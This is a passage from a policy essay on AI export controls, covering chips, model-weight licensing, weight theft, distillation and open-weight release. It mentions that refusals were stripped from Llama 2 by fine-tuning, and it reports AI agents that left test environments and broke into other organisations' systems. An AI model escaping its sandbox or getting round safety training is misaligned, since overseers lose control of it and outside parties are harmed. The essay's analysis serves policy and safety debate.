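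Patents are also an uncertain measure of what a country can make. Chinese companies filed fewer patents overseas after the controls, and *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests they may have done so partly because they lost foreign customers. It also finds that American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields, relative to other fields. Patent counts can't show whether SMIC's yield has improved, which matters more for AI than the number of inventions.

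I think these studies suggest that controls can seriously damage the companies they target and can also lead other Chinese companies to invest in replacements. The studies provide much less evidence about how quickly China can replace a technology as difficult as EUV lithography, since most of the companies they cover make much simpler products.

### Would China have done it anyway?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls created the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes heavy public investment, rules that steer government purchases to Chinese suppliers, and a growing market for Chinese chipmaking equipment. It concludes that the controls limit China's access to advanced technology in the short term but have made its effort to replace that technology more urgent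 and better coordinated. India made a similar complaint about missile embargoes.

Supporters of the restrictions reply that Beijing had decided to develop domestic substitutes long before they were imposed. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness that China had to fix to lead the field by 2030. Huawei announced the first Ascend 910 in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, find that Chinese patents in technologies the Pentagon considers critical have multiplied without falling in quality relative to American ones. Fewer than one in ten of these Chinese patents involved an inventor with American experience or training.

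China had spent public money on chip factories and designs, but its AI companies preferred Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024, more than a year after the American chip rule of October 2022. The controls gave Huawei customers it had been unable to win, along with revenue and practical experience.

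American controls probably increased the demand for Chinese chips and reduced the ability to make them. Without the controls on chipmaking equipment, SMIC could probably have bought EUV machines, and without the rules against Huawei, TSMC might still be making Huawei's chips. China would very likely have more computing power today without the controls, though more of it would come from Nvidia and less from Huawei.

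Selling China slightly older chips to keep its companies dependent on American technology, as some propose the United States should do, might have worked in 2021. By 2026, Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H200 even after Washington had allowed them, perhaps because it had learned that Washington could stop them again. Shipments of the chip had halted by late November, and Tao quotes an analyst who expected a long halt to speed up the switch to domestic chips. Removing the controls now would probably not restore Nvidia's old position.

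### Better algorithms as a substitute for chips

A developer that is short of chips can also find ways to use fewer. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Tencent used H20 chips for its Hunyuan-Large model before the United States restricted them. Hunyuan-Large divides its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each word, which saves a lot of computation. Gupta and colleagues argue that such improvements have eroded the advantage the United States gained from its controls.

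Researchers measure this progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computing each year's best methods need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the computing needed to match a famous 2012 model had fallen 44-fold by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed halves every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The uncertainty is large, ranging from a halving every 5 months to one every 14, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

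If algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year, a little over a year of progress makes up for a chip that is three times slower, which is the gap between the Ascend 910C and Nvidia's B200. But improvements spread through published papers and released models, so American developers can use them too, and they have more chips to use them on. Better algorithms therefore reduce the time a weaker developer needs to match a given American model, without necessarily reducing the American lead.

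Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of the computing power of its American rival. To close that gap with algorithms alone, it would have to halve the computing power needed to reproduce the rival's model a little more than three times, which would take about 27 months. If its supply of chips also doubled every nine months, as the capacity of newly sold chips has done worldwide, it could reproduce the model in about 14 months.

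The observed gap is shorter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind, and in early 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. Analysts estimate this lag by comparing when American and Chinese models first reached the same level on a set of tests. I would treat about seven months as the best available figure, though it is quite uncertain.

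Several things could explain why Chinese companies do better than the calculation predicts. They rent and smuggle chips, American companies divide their computing power among many projects, and some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a method known as distillation. Test scores may also overstate the ability of Chinese models if their developers optimise for well-known tests, and the tests leave out any stronger models that laboratories have not released.

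Tao cites a CNBC report from late November 2026 that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. Xiang thought that China could still match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available. That is reasonable, since Ascend chips already run finished models fairly well.

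Someone who wants an American lead may think a seven-month lead justifies the controls, especially if progress is fast. The delay is less reassuring to someone worried about dangerous abilities, because Chinese companies would still develop them and other developers will follow as the cost falls. Sytsma therefore argues that governments should use the delay to build defences and to control whatever else a person would need to turn an AI's help into harm. For a biological weapon, that could mean the laboratory materials, which may stay scarce long after the models are easy to obtain.

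## Restricting the transfer of model weights

Chip restrictions slow down a company that wants to train a model. A trained model is a file, so a government that wants to keep the model's abilities from others has to control the file too.

A server with eight AI chips weighs more than 100 kilograms, and a smuggler has to buy, relabel and ship each one. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in four and a half hours. Each copy works as well as the original, and whoever receives it can make more.

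A developer also cannot recall weights after releasing them. In February 2023, Meta offered a model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but thousands of people could already have had one, so a single leak defeated Meta's attempt to choose who received the model.

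The weights of a closed model, one whose developer does not publish them, are easier to guard than chips. They sit on servers that the developer and a few cloud companies control, while Nvidia sells chips to many customers. Once a copy leaks, however, the weights are almost impossible to control.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has tried to restrict exports of files before. Until 1996 it classified strong encryption software as a munition. Such software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Exporters could fairly easily get permission for products with keys of up to 40 bits, but not for stronger ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers.

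Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for possibly exporting it illegally, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The rules also treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a cryptography textbook containing source code, the human-readable form of a program, but that exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this difference to export a new version as more than 6,000 printed pages, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

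Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption method with its source code, and the State Department said this needed a licence. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, and found that the licensing system unlawfully required permission to publish. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a final appeal ruling.

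From January 2000, the new rules allowed companies to sell encryption products of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single government review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government. Foreign competition had weakened the case for the old limits. A 1999 study at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so foreign customers could get strong encryption without an American supplier.

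The old limits also did damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys that American companies had once built for export. Engineers had left these keys in the software for compatibility.

Model weights, like encryption software, can spread through publication, which leaves an exporter no buyer to check. In both cases, one country's restriction also fails if developers elsewhere publish something as good. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys became useless as computers improved, and a limit based on training compute likewise becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

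Model weights differ from encryption software mainly in how much they cost to produce. A student could write a strong encryption program, as could thousands of programmers outside the United States. Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, so a restriction on weights starts with far fewer possible suppliers. The largest models also need a rack of expensive chips to run, whereas the encryption program PGP ran on a home computer.

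The free speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code. The appeals panel stressed that its ruling covered only source code, which programmers read and discuss. Nobody can read a trillion numbers and understand what they express, so weights look more like a compiled program that only a machine uses. But a developer who publishes weights with a paper about them is taking part in scientific debate. American courts have not settled the question, and a government that banned publication would probably face a long lawsuit.

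### The licence requirement of January 2025

The United States has tried to license exports of model weights only once, as part of the Biden administration's worldwide framework for AI chips. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the restrictions on weights as the first of their kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by arguing that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, for example by giving them procedures and helping them solve problems. It also cited the risks of cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

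The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would need about 117 days to perform that many. In January 2025 no model had reached the threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so the rule was meant for the next generation of models.

A company needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any other country, with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside 18 allied countries. An exception let companies from the United States and those allies store weights in most other places if the building met security conditions. An American company could have run its best model from a secure data centre in Malaysia, but could not have given a copy to a Malaysian company without a licence. The exception did not cover China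 or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The bureau also claimed authority over weights made abroad by foreigners if the training used chips covered by American rules, as almost all advanced chips are. The rule's text, reproduced in the online legal archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extends this to foreign versions adapted with further training. An Indian company that trained a very large closed model in India on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send its own weights to Brazil. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls the scope "breathtaking". The firm doubts that foreign developers would have known about the claim or obeyed it, and notes that the bureau's claims over foreign-made goods had already outgrown its ability to enforce them.

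If a customer from outside the allied countries rented computers to train a model above the threshold, the American cloud provider would have had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. The bureau warned that weights were likely to leave the country because of "their digital nature".

### Why open-weight models were exempt

The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had published. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains this as a continuation of American export policy, which generally exempts published technology. The bureau also gave its own reason, that the economic and social benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as quoted in the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of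 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that the rule would not inhibit publication "in any way".

This followed a July 2024 review in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open weights for the time being because the evidence of danger was too thin. The NTIA recommended that the government keep monitoring them. The word "currently" in the bureau's reasoning likewise left room for later restrictions.

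Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg point out that a second exemption covered closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or smuggle a model when a better one was free to download. This is sensible, but it means that what the American government can control depends on the strongest model anyone has published. If a Chinese company published a model better than an American company's closed one, the American company could export its own model's weights without a licence.

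The rule could therefore protect only closed models that were more capable than the best open one. If open models trailed by about seven months, the average Chinese lag, each closed model would have lost its protection roughly that long after its release. Like the rising limits on computers in the 1990s, the rule was better suited to keeping a lead than to guarding against a particular danger.

Training compute was also a rough guide to ability. The bureau called it a "reasonable proxy" for performance, which was probably true of models trained in similar ways. But a week after the bureau announced the rule, DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's best public model on many mathematics and programming tests. Training R1 took about 4×10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold, so the rule would have exempted it even as a closed model.

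### The end of the weights control

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It argued that dropping the framework would help keep the United States ahead in AI. No company ever had to apply for a licence to export weights under the framework.

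GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the framework was still legally in force because the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal it. The department had told the auditors that its announcement only began that process. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce the framework was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

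The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on renting chips abroad. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's text mentions only the rescission of the regulations that implemented the framework, without singling out weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau kept one licence exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide claim over foreign-made chips, but removed 4E091, the control list entry for model weights. The new rule does not replace that entry.

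The United States therefore no longer has an export control written for model weights. Its catch-all rules should still cover a company that knowingly sends weights to a foreign nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. They do not help if the company does not know about the weapons programme, or if someone obtains the weights without asking the company.

### Theft

Licensing rules do not stop thieves, so protecting weights from theft depends on computer security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and tampering with hardware before delivery. It sets out five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one before.

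| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading spy agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
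| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the best agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach level 5 without years of work and help from national security agencies. This is difficult partly because developers use the weights constantly, running them on thousands of networked chips to serve customers and giving engineers access to repair and improve the system. A company could not lock its weights in a vault, as a government can with plutonium, and still earn money from them.

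Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025. One limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, this slows theft and gives staff time to notice. At a limit of ten megabits a second, for example, two terabytes would take more than 18 days to copy out. Anthropic said these controls were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company, which are the threats a rival state would pose.

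Insiders have already taken valuable AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while preparing to work for Chinese companies. A California jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The case shows that a single employee can keep copying files for a long time, although these files did not include a model.

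The January 2025 rule would have done little to prevent the theft of model weights. Its storage conditions applied only to weights held outside the United States, so a spy could still have tried to steal a copy in California. Requiring American developers to meet a given security level at home would regulate possession of the technology, which export law was not written to do.

### Distillation

A competitor can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, especially on the kinds of tasks the questions cover.

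In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which is not sold in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming and operating a computer |
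| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning and grading answers |

That is only about 700 exchanges per account, so a single account could pass for an ordinary customer. Anthropic says it traced the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical details. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

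Other American developers made similar complaints the same month. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

These companies compete with the ones they accuse, and they have not published the records that would let outsiders check their claims. Anthropic also used its report to argue for chip controls. The numbers for DeepSeek are small enough that some of the use may have been ordinary testing, but the numbers for MiniMax are much harder to explain that way.

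DeepSeek's own research indicates how useful such data is. In January 2025, the company trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples written mostly by R1, and the one with 32 billion weights performed about as well on difficult mathematics as o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be about 16 times as many examples. But distillation does not replace ordinary training. If an exchange averaged 1,000 words or pieces of words, all 16 million exchanges together would come to about a tenth of one percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer using distillation still needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it.

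Export rules barely restrict distillation. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download the software or obtain its code. On that view, a Chinese developer can collect millions of answers from Claude without any transfer of controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrowed this position for large amounts of rented computing, but answering a distiller's questions takes far less computing.

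That leaves the companies to police their own customers. They can close suspicious accounts, limit how many questions each customer can ask, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which makes the best training material. Each measure inconveniences honest customers. A developer that sells a model's answers to the public cannot completely prevent people from training other models on them.

### Open-weight release

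Publishing a model's weights spreads it more widely than any other kind of transfer, and Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released weights that anyone can download, run and adapt. American export law cannot stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing its weights, and the 2025 rule was not designed to. After publication, the developer has no more control over the weights than if a thief had published them, though the release is visible to everyone.

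Publishing a model's weights also lets users remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can undo this with further training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the refusals from the largest chat version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, for less than $200. The developer cannot detect or reverse such changes, whereas a company that runs its own model can update its safeguards overnight.

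The weights of American models have reached users whom export controls are meant to exclude. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no way to enforce them. The model was small and the researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, so it was probably closer to an experiment than a working military tool.

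The American government has mostly encouraged open weights since 2025, partly to keep other countries from depending on Chinese ones. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single leading model, and compared open weights to open-source software, which companies and federal agencies have built on for decades. The comparison is good on cost and competition but weaker on safety, because a flaw in open-source software can be repaired with an update, and nobody can make the owner of a downloaded model install one.

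*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they might extend a new system of government reviews to open-weight models, which were exempt at the time. The reviews are voluntary and test advanced models before release. President Trump ordered the creation of the system on 3 June.

Testing a model before publishing its weights makes more sense than testing it afterwards, because the developer can still decide to keep them. But a US government review would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which only China's government could force to stop publishing weights. If American companies held back a model and a Chinese company published an equally good one seven months later, the review would have delayed the danger by seven months.

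Supporters of open release use the same fact to argue that American restraint is pointless. They are right about a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. But an American company that published the world's strongest model would eliminate a seven-month delay, which could matter if defenders were using the time.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

A developer can also restrict access when no law requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally, because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

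This was a transfer restriction in which Anthropic decided who got access. It was tighter than an export licence because customers received the model's answers, not its weights, and Anthropic could cut them off at any time, but it was looser in that no government had to approve the recipients. No rule prevented Anthropic from changing its mind or a competitor from selling something equivalent.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) concluded from public evidence that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. These findings support Anthropic's caution but don't prove that a general release would have caused serious harm.

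The restriction lasted about two months for the general public. On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. From then on, Anthropic relied mainly on controlling what the model would do and less on choosing who could use it.

A two-month delay helps a company repair known flaws, though many organisations take longer than that to install updates. The delay was short because Anthropic had a product to sell and rivals close behind. A private restriction works while the developer has a lead and is willing to lose some revenue. It also depends on the weights staying secret, since a stolen copy would lack the safeguards that reroute dangerous requests.

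### Whether chips still limit a stolen model

Defenders of chip controls reply that weights are of limited use without hardware. Lennart Heim made this case after the release of R1. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of a model and serve fewer users, even if it gets the weights for free. On this view, a leaked model harms the United States much less than its developer's secrecy suggests, as long as the chip controls remain effective.

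DeepSeek reported that over 24 hours in February 2025 it ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, which produced 168 billion words or pieces of words. That is a tiny fraction of China's chips, but the models were small by later standards and customers mostly wanted short answers. AI agents that work for hours on a single task use far more. A company that wanted to run millions of them, or a government that wanted to use them to speed up its own research, would soon run short of chips, so Heim's argument is strong for a contest between countries.

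The need for chips is a much weaker constraint on a small group with a dangerous purpose. At one byte per weight, which usually reduces quality slightly, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave uninspected. At DeepSeek's rate, 16 chips would produce about 1.5 billion words or pieces of words a day. A small cluster is less efficient and a leading American model may be slower, but even a tenth of that rate would be over a hundred million words a day, which is more than a criminal group could use.

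Some tasks, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws, fall between these cases. They benefit from scale but don't need a national industry. Chip controls would slow an attacker who had a few hundred chips and wanted tens of thousands, but would not keep the attacker from starting.

A given ability also needs less hardware over time. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion weights fits in about 16 gigabytes if each weight takes up half a byte, so it can run on a single gaming graphics card. Export controls on data-centre chips do not apply to a card that someone already has at home.

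## What transfer restrictions leave unregulated

If chip controls worked perfectly, nobody would smuggle restricted chips into China or rent them to Chinese companies abroad, Chinese factories could not make good substitutes, and the weights of leading models would stay with their developers. American companies would still be free to build whatever they liked. Some dangers of AI would shrink, but others would not change.

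### Dangers that would shrink

Perfect transfer controls would help most against hostile governments. A state with few chips could run only a small number of AI agents for cyberattacks, weapons research or spying on its own citizens. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so gains from the controls. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China could still use the older models it already has, so the controls would reduce the threat but not eliminate it.

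Transfer restrictions would also make it harder for terrorists and criminals to train a model or run a stolen one. But export officials sort buyers mostly by country, and some dangerous groups are based in friendly countries. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, was based in Japan, where buyers can generally import American AI chips without a licence. A similar group today could buy chips there or pay for an American company's chatbot.

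Controls would also leave fewer companies at the frontier, because a developer without enough chips could not keep up. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that three to five companies in the United States and one in China were building models near the frontier, and that whether the Chinese company stayed there depended on how many chips it could get. By that count, perfect controls would have removed one of four to six companies.

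### Dangers that would remain

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission may investigate both companies. Both are American and can buy the best chips on sale, so even a perfect embargo on China would not have prevented the break-ins.

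A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is as dangerous in California as in Hangzhou. Accidents also tend to happen where the work is done. The Soviet Union had not imported the anthrax that escaped from its plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

Insiders can misuse a technology too. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Export controls on germs could not have stopped someone who already worked with them.

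Export controls also do not limit how the supplying country's government and companies use the power that AI gives them. Amodei worries about a fully automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders, and about AI that pieces together people's private lives from data the government can buy. He thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Effective controls could increase this danger, since they would leave the strongest systems with a few companies under one government.

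Amodei wants the chip controls tightened and credits them with much of the American lead. But he says they are not enough, and lists them among the measures safety advocates supported because nothing stronger seemed possible. He proposes a law that would require independent tests of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and let the government block those that failed. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

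Such a law would apply to American developers at home, where export rules do little. But it would mainly control release, and an agent could escape during testing, before anyone decides whether to release it.

### An example with invented dates

When the leading country develops a dangerous capability, such as an AI that can run a large cyberattack without human help, its rival develops it some time later. Export controls lengthen that lag, while a ban that both countries obey postpones the date when the leading country first develops the capability.

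All the dates here are invented. The leader reaches the capability in January 2030. The rival would follow six months later without controls, but controls stretch the lag to 18 months. Researchers find reliable safeguards in January 2032, whatever either government does. The last column adds up the months during which each country has the capability without the safeguards.

| Policy | Leader gets it | Rival gets it | Months without safeguards |
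|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | January 2030 | July 2030 | 24 + 18 = 42 |
| Controls | January 2030 | July 2031 | 24 + 6 = 30 |
| Controls, and the leader waits a year | January 2031 | July 2031 | 12 + 6 = 18 |
| Three-year ban in both countries | January 2033 | July 2033 | 0 |

Transfer restrictions reduce only the rival's share of the total time spent without safeguards. Even if they kept the capability from the rival forever, the leader would still have it for 24 months without safeguards. That period gets shorter only if the leader waits, by choice or because a ban requires it.

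The example is simplified. It treats a month in the leader's hands as being as dangerous as a month in the rival's, which many people in Washington and Beijing would reject, for opposite reasons. Researchers may need advanced systems to work out the safeguards, so a ban might delay the safeguards too. The rival also learns from the leader's published research and by distilling the leader's models, so if the leader waited, the rival would probably arrive later than in the table.

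If only the leader stopped for three years, the rival would get there first, in July 2030 without controls or July 2031 with them. So controls can make it less risky for one country to stop on its own, provided it intends to stop.

### Has anyone used a lead to slow down?

The third row of the table gives the best safety argument for export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would prevent it. A country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also supports strict hardware controls as a defence against AI-enabled totalitarianism.

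Developers have sometimes held back a model when they were ahead. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It says it began offering Claude to customers in 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, which kept models of that class from the general public for about two months.

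These cases support Amodei's argument, and the first fits especially well because Anthropic's restraint ended as its lead shrank. But in all of them, the company only delayed a release. Holding a model back protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the company still has the system and can keep building the next one. A delay would not reduce the leader's 24 months in the example, because they are counted from when the leader has the capability, whether or not it sells it. Clear public cases of a company slowing its research to use up a lead are much harder to find.

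Export controls also don't give an individual American company room to slow down. They hold back Chinese developers, but an American company that paused for six months would mostly lose customers and staff to other American companies, which can buy the same chips. This would be true even if the United States had a two-year lead over China. Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree to slow down together.

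People who favour the controls have noticed the problem. According to Quartz, Amodei argues in his January essay that the prize is too great to trust anyone inside the race to slow it down. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, writes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that voluntary industry pauses cannot change the race either. If they are right, only a government can use a national lead to slow down, by imposing the same rules on all its companies.

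On 19 November 2026, three days after his administration tightened the chip rules, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. The voluntary reviews he ordered in June are a small step towards using the American lead in AI for safety, but companies may decline them.

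A later president might take a different view, and by then it would be too late to create a lead. That is a good reason to keep the controls, but it means their safety benefit depends on a future decision, and the lead may disappear before that decision is made. Chinese companies have trailed by only about seven months on average.

### Whether controls make China race harder

Controls could also backfire by making the rival work harder to develop its own technology. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Indian officials made a similar complaint about missile controls.

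Bessent's remarks in November partly support the commentators. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington now lets them buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. But he thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Both accounts come from interested parties, since the commentators want the controls to look futile and Bessent wants them to look effective.

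China may be trying harder, as the commentators say, but the controls could still be slowing it down. If extra Chinese effort cut the longer lag in the invented example from 18 months to 12, the total time without safeguards would rise from 30 months to 36, still less than the 42 months without controls. Controls would fail on this measure only if the extra effort brought the lag below the original six months.

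That seems unlikely for the next few years, because effort alone can't easily overcome a shortage of advanced chips. It is more plausible in the long run, if China builds a chip industry that it would not otherwise have built. China's government also keeps asking Washington to loosen the rules, which would be odd if it thought they helped China, although it could sensibly want foreign chips now and its own chips later.

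Nobody has good evidence on whether a country that is behind takes fewer precautions. A Chinese developer under pressure to catch up might skip safety tests, but so might an American developer worried about losing its lead.

### Whether a smaller group is easier to coordinate

Governments can reach agreements more easily when only a few parties matter. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 missile treaty alone, and the chemical weapons ban depended heavily on the two countries with most of the stockpiles. If dozens of countries could train dangerous models, inspectors would have far more sites to watch, and any one government could spoil the agreement by refusing to sign.

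Chip controls have probably kept out some would-be developers, but it is less clear that they have reduced the number in China. Amodei counted one Chinese company near the frontier in early 2025. A year later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were all publishing strong open-weight models. The controls leak, so we can't infer from this what perfect controls would do. Cost may also limit the number of frontier developers more than export law does, since few companies anywhere can afford the chips.

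Having few developers helps only if those that remain will agree to limits. The controls leave in place the American companies, which are the most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. Any worldwide limit would also need China's consent more than any other country's. Cutting off China's chip supply does not remove the need to negotiate with it. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime refused to admit China and still had to ask it to follow their rules.

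Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would adopt common safety rules, and other countries could join once they met the standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. The ozone treaty's trade rules worked similarly, but every country that joined accepted the same ban. A country that joined Amodei's coalition would get access to chips and accept safety tests, but its companies could still build more powerful AI.

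### Chips as something to trade

China wants the restrictions lifted, so the United States could in principle offer to lift some of them in exchange for limits on AI that both countries accept. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that the Chinese government was trying to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. If so, Beijing would value a promise not to add controls.

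*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which a country that makes a reckless bid for superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* sets out their advice that the United States should threaten retaliation and build up its capacity for cyberattacks. Chip controls serve a different purpose in their plan, which is to keep computing power from "dangerous people", and governments would guard AI chips more as they guard uranium.

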